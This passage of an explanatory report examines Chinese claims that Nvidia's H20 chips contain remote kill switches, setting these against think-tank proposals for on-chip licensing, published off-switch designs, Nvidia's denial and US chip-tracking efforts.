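"Secure, Governable Chips" said that current AI chips lacked some of the components in its design and that the existing components needed hardening against attack, which it estimated would take 18 months to four years. Yuyuan Tantian omitted these details. It conceded that some functions might not yet be on the chips, but only to argue that Washington could get its allies to add them.

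Yuyuan Tantian also cited "a detailed report" on on-chip governance, without naming it at that point, and wrote that Nvidia's AI chips already had most of the required functions, "although some have not yet been activated". This made the gap look even smaller, because it implied that the inactive functions were already in the chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote in their summary that some components were absent, a difference that matters to someone deciding whether to buy an H20.

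The article also omitted the passage that would have best supported its claim. In that passage, "Secure, Governable Chips" says that Washington need not use the features immediately after mandating them, though this, too, is about future chips.

The article also lists functions that are not in the summary, including timed location checks, which CNAS put first in its later working paper. Yuyuan Tantian seems to have combined several American proposals into one system.

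### Other Chinese readings

The Global Times article appeared at about the same time and did not name the CNAS report. It relied on Chinese security experts, and one of its main sources was the threat intelligence center of Qi An Xin, a cybersecurity company that Yuyuan Tantian had also consulted. In the Global Times, Qi An Xin was discussing chips in general when it suggested that someone might add a circuit to a chip's power management or alter its start-up program. The Yuyuan Tantian article described similar methods. Because the two articles share this source, they are not independent support for the claim that the H20 contains such a circuit or program.

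Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told the newspaper that drivers, the software a computer uses to control a chip, were complex enough to hide code that located a device using nearby Wi-Fi. He also said that American intelligence agencies might plant a back door without the manufacturer's cooperation. That would make Nvidia's denial less reassuring, but it is unrelated to a scheme in which manufacturers openly issue licenses.

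CCTV News described American intentions in the same way as Yuyuan Tantian. In a report summarized by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通, cybersecurity expert Yan Huaizhi compared a back door to a seller secretly fitting an electronic key to a smart lock. The seller could then open the customer's door at any time, or lock it permanently.

On 5 December 2026, the news site of Phoenix, a Chinese media company, published a very different account of the CNAS report. In *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (roughly, "Behind the Nvidia hearing, the Anthropic faction's five-year hunt"), the pseudonymous Sleepy (2026) treated Nvidia as the target of on-chip governance rather than Washington's accomplice. Sleepy argued that people connected to Anthropic, the American AI company, had been behind nearly every attempt to restrict Nvidia's sales since 2021.

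Sleepy correctly described "Secure, Governable Chips" as a think-tank proposal for remote checks and periodically renewed licenses. The article says that Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the research. It also cites an earlier, more explicit proposal from April 2023 by Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy and was then on Anthropic's board. He proposed hardware features that could allow emergency interventions such as remote shutdown.

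These connections show that the report came from a small network of people with overlapping funders and employers, but they are much weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Sleepy partly concedes this with a story about American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists and bootleggers both supported for their own reasons, without needing to conspire.

### What happened to H20 sales

Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20, but the Yuyuan Tantian article was probably not the cause. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks. Most of that period was before the article appeared. Officials discouraged the chips most strongly for government and national security work.

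Less than a week later, the Chinese press reported that Tencent had enough AI chips and no plans to buy H20s, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). Tencent said it would rely on more efficient software and domestic chips. China later barred its major technology companies from buying any Nvidia chips, as the newsletter piece *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* recounts.

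Three reasons could plausibly explain Beijing's behavior, and it may have acted on all of them. One is security, which would explain its special concern about government work. Beijing had reason to be cautious even without finding a back door, because American politicians were openly discussing tracking and disabling exported chips.

The summons was also useful in trade negotiations. It came two days after American and Chinese officials finished a round of talks in Sweden. The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips* quotes Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics as saying that China could now do without Nvidia's chips and could easily put them "on the negotiating table".

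The third reason is self-reliance. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts the Trump administration's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology with Beijing's effort to escape that dependence. Much of the Yuyuan Tantian article fits this explanation better than the security one. It criticized the H20 for having only about 20% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, and for delivering about 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, short of China's energy-saving standard of 0.5. These shortcomings would matter little if the authorities believed Washington could turn the chip off.

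The claim that the H20 was not advanced was also selective. According to Sleepy, Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, had also co-written an April 2025 paper that found the H20 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a trained model). Chinese customers had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, according to the paper.

Chinese companies have continued to move away from Nvidia. In December 2026, the technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance planned to shift part of their Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. It attributed the plans to uncertainty about supply after the new American rules on using chips in overseas data centers.

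## Do Nvidia's chips contain a remote kill switch?

There is no public evidence that they do. Nvidia's recent data-center chips have several security features that an operating license could build on, but nobody has shown that they contain a license check, or a timer or command that would shut them down. Nvidia denies that its chips have a kill switch, but outsiders can't fully verify this because the designs are secret.

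### What the chips are known to have

Most of the public detail is about the H100, which belongs to the same generation of Nvidia chips as the H20. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the RAND study's description of the H100. That description doesn't cover the H20, which probably has most of the same features.

Nvidia fuses cryptographic keys into each H100 at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. This check, known as secure boot, prevents anyone, including the owner, from replacing the firmware with a doctored version. Secure boot can stop a chip from working, but only if the firmware fails the check. The chip runs the check on its own, and the result doesn't depend on who owns the chip or where it is.

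The H100 also supports remote attestation as part of confidential computing, a feature mainly for customers who rent chips in someone else's data center and don't want the operator to see their data. The chip issues a signed report about itself, and a protected area of the server's main processor checks it. If the check fails, the customer can withhold the data, but attestation does not switch the chip off.

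The H100 also has counters that record how many calculations it performs, how much data it moves and how much power it uses. The RAND researchers suggested adapting these into a meter with a limit set by a license. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to build such a meter but the weakest against a determined attacker, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and they are accessible through firmware.

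"Secure, Governable Chips" was right that existing chips had many of the parts its design needed. The H100 can identify itself, protect its firmware and measure its own use, but it has no known rule that makes it stop working when a license expires.

### What a remote shutdown would also need

Nvidia would have to add a license check that the owner could not skip. Secure boot would help, since the owner couldn't edit the check out of signed firmware. But the owner could keep using older firmware without the check, unless the chip refused to run it.

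The chip would also need something to trigger the shutdown. Because an owner could avoid an outside command by disconnecting the chip, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a "deadman's switch." Like the operating license, it stops the chip unless the chip has recently received permission to continue.

The hardest requirement is to withstand an owner with physical access to the chip. The owner could disturb the chip's voltage or fire a laser at it during the license check, hoping to cause an error that makes it skip the check. The owner could also try to edit the circuit with a focused ion beam. If the mechanism depends on a single check, one successful attack may be enough to defeat it.

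A secret sabotage circuit, like the one Yuyuan Tantian imagined, would need less than a licensing system does, because it would not have to handle licenses and owners would not attack it as long as they didn't know it was there. The apparent lack of a licensing system in Nvidia's chips therefore doesn't rule out a hidden circuit.

### An off-switch for future chips

Petrie published his paper in September 2025, less than two months after the CAC summoned Nvidia. In 2024 he had worked out how to run an operating license on existing chips through firmware. The new paper proposes a much more secure version for future chips.

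His design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and each has its own usage allowance:

1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that number and sends it back.
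4. The block verifies the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

An old license doesn't work because it contains the wrong random number. The chip therefore doesn't have to record every used license in scarce permanent memory, as it did in the firmware version. But the owner needs new licenses every time the chip loses power.

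To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Petrie writes that the "next generation of AI accelerators" could include all this. He would have had little reason to propose it if he thought Nvidia's chips already had a strong off-switch. In April 2026, Ansari also classed off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development, meaning that they were technically plausible but had no working prototype. Ansari thought a weaker license built on chips' existing security features would be closer to deployment.

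Petrie and Ansari both relied on public information. Their papers are good evidence that a robust off-switch was not an established technology, which counts against the CAC's claim that "remote shutdown" had matured. They are much weaker evidence about what a company or an intelligence agency might have hidden in a particular chip.

### Nvidia's denial

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, answered the Chinese allegation in a company blog post in August 2025. "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips," he wrote. "No kill switches. No spyware." Much of the post is about what American lawmakers should not require, and CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* suggests that the post was aimed at Washington at least as much as at Beijing.

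Reber argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that one flaw can't bring down the whole system, but anyone who gained control of a kill switch could disable every chip that had it. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centers, so the damage could be severe.

His historical example was the Clipper chip. In 1994 a researcher showed that only a 16-bit code protected the government's access to the encrypted messages. The code had 65,536 possible values, so users could find one that kept the encryption working while shutting the government out.

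This example supports only part of Reber's argument. It shows that a government can design such a mechanism badly and that users can then get around it, but nobody in this attack took over the government's access. Dual EC, a component that the National Security Agency promoted for use in security products, fits his warning better. According to CPO Magazine, hackers later worked out how to use it for their own spying.

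"Secure, Governable Chips" proposes a mechanism that would be public, hardened against attack and open to testing by outsiders, so Reber's objections to secret back doors and to controls without the user's knowledge don't apply to it. His objection about a single point of failure still applies, because somebody would have to hold the key that signs the licenses.

Petrie warns that a thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licenses, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. He suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each license, keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also wants licenses to last long enough, perhaps days, that a network failure wouldn't stop the chips. These measures would reduce the risks, but a chip that doesn't need a license to run doesn't face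 them at all.

However, Nvidia's chips already have a related weakness. They accept firmware with a valid signature, so anyone who stole the signing key could make malicious firmware look genuine. The thief would still have to get the firmware onto the chips, and an operating license would add a new way to stop the chips from working. But Nvidia can't avoid central keys altogether if it wants secure boot.

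### What would count as proof?

Nvidia's denial is some evidence that its chips have no kill switch. The company knows far more about its chips than its critics do, and it would risk lawsuits and the loss of foreign customers if someone proved that it had lied. It also denied back doors, kill switches and spyware, which leaves it little room to argue later that the denial was technically true.

Nvidia's denial doesn't prove that its chips have no kill switch. An employee or a supplier might have tampered with a chip without the company's knowledge. Nvidia also issued the denial in August 2025, and a later firmware update could in principle add a license check. That possibility exists for most devices whose maker can update them, and it doesn't mean that a kill switch is already there.

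A buyer could look for physical evidence of a kill switch. To catch tampering during manufacture, Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the approved design. A Chinese laboratory could obtain plenty of H20s, but it wouldn't have Nvidia's confidential design for comparison, and it would have to find a small circuit among billions of transistors. Imaging would also miss a back door in the firmware, which would have to be examined separately.

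Neither the CAC's announcement of the summons nor the Chinese articles about sabotage included findings of this kind. In August 2025, CPO Magazine wrote that no public evidence supported the accusation. In December, The Decoder still reported only questions from the Chinese regulator and a denial from Nvidia. An independent researcher who found a kill switch in such a widely sold chip would have good reason to publish the finding, so the lack of such a publication is mild evidence against one.

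American statements about what was technically possible don't show that Nvidia's chips contain a kill switch either. In May 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Bill Foster said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* noted at the time that the tracking technology existed "even if not the disablement".

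### Tracking is not a kill switch

Since August 2025, three developments have made it easier to believe that the US government controls Nvidia's chips remotely, but all three are about locating chips.

| Development | Is it on the chip? | Can the owner refuse it? | Can it disable the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trackers that US authorities reportedly placed in shipments | No | Yes, by finding and removing them | No |
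| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | No, but it uses security features on the chip | Usually; Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use it | Nvidia has not described any such function |
| Tracking under the Chip Security Act | Depends on the method; inspections need nothing on the chip | Probably not, if the bill becomes law | The latest text does not require it |

In August 2025, Reuters reported on tracking devices in shipments of AI servers. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, anonymous sources said that US authorities had put them in shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. Nvidia replied that it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products. Both statements can be true, because someone else can add a tracker after a shipment leaves the factory. Resellers in Asia reportedly remove the trackers before sending the hardware on, according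 to Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*.

The same month, five days after the CAC summoned Nvidia, a senior US official said the government was still discussing what "types of software or physical changes" could improve chip tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). That discussion would have been largely unnecessary if the H20 had already contained a complete American tracking system.

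### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could estimate its chips' locations. Nvidia called it a "customer-installed software agent" for monitoring the health and inventory of a data center's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. The software uses the chips' confidential computing features and estimates location from communication delays, not GPS. Nvidia expected to offer it first for Blackwell, the generation after the H20's.

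It isn't a back door in the strict sense, because the customer knowingly installs it. It also fits a distinction Reber had drawn in August between optional software under the user's control and a switch wired into the chip.

That distinction has since become less clear. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the software's records feed into BIS audits and that it covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

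The affected companies can still technically decline to install the software, but they may lose their relationship with Nvidia if they do. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers would have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. This commercial pressure could be very effective, but it would not stop a chip that a company already owned from working.

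### Was tracking feasible all along?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Foster gave a different account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays it. Foster said Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but when technical safeguards came up they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

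Foster is a co-sponsor of the bill and the only source for these conversations, so his account needs some caution. But other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne (Aarne also co-wrote "Secure, Governable Chips") that a network of several dozen servers for timing the chips' replies would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia made its own tool compulsory for some customers less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared.

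The industry association had a better case about reliability at scale. Trade groups wanted the technology validated across a global deployment before the law required it, and verifying 100,000 chips in cooperative customers' data centers is easier than verifying chips held by smugglers. Voltgrid News also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to find a particular building.

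The industry association and Foster were arguing about location, so their dispute doesn't settle whether remote shutdown is feasible. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips and a check that the license is valid before a chip can connect.
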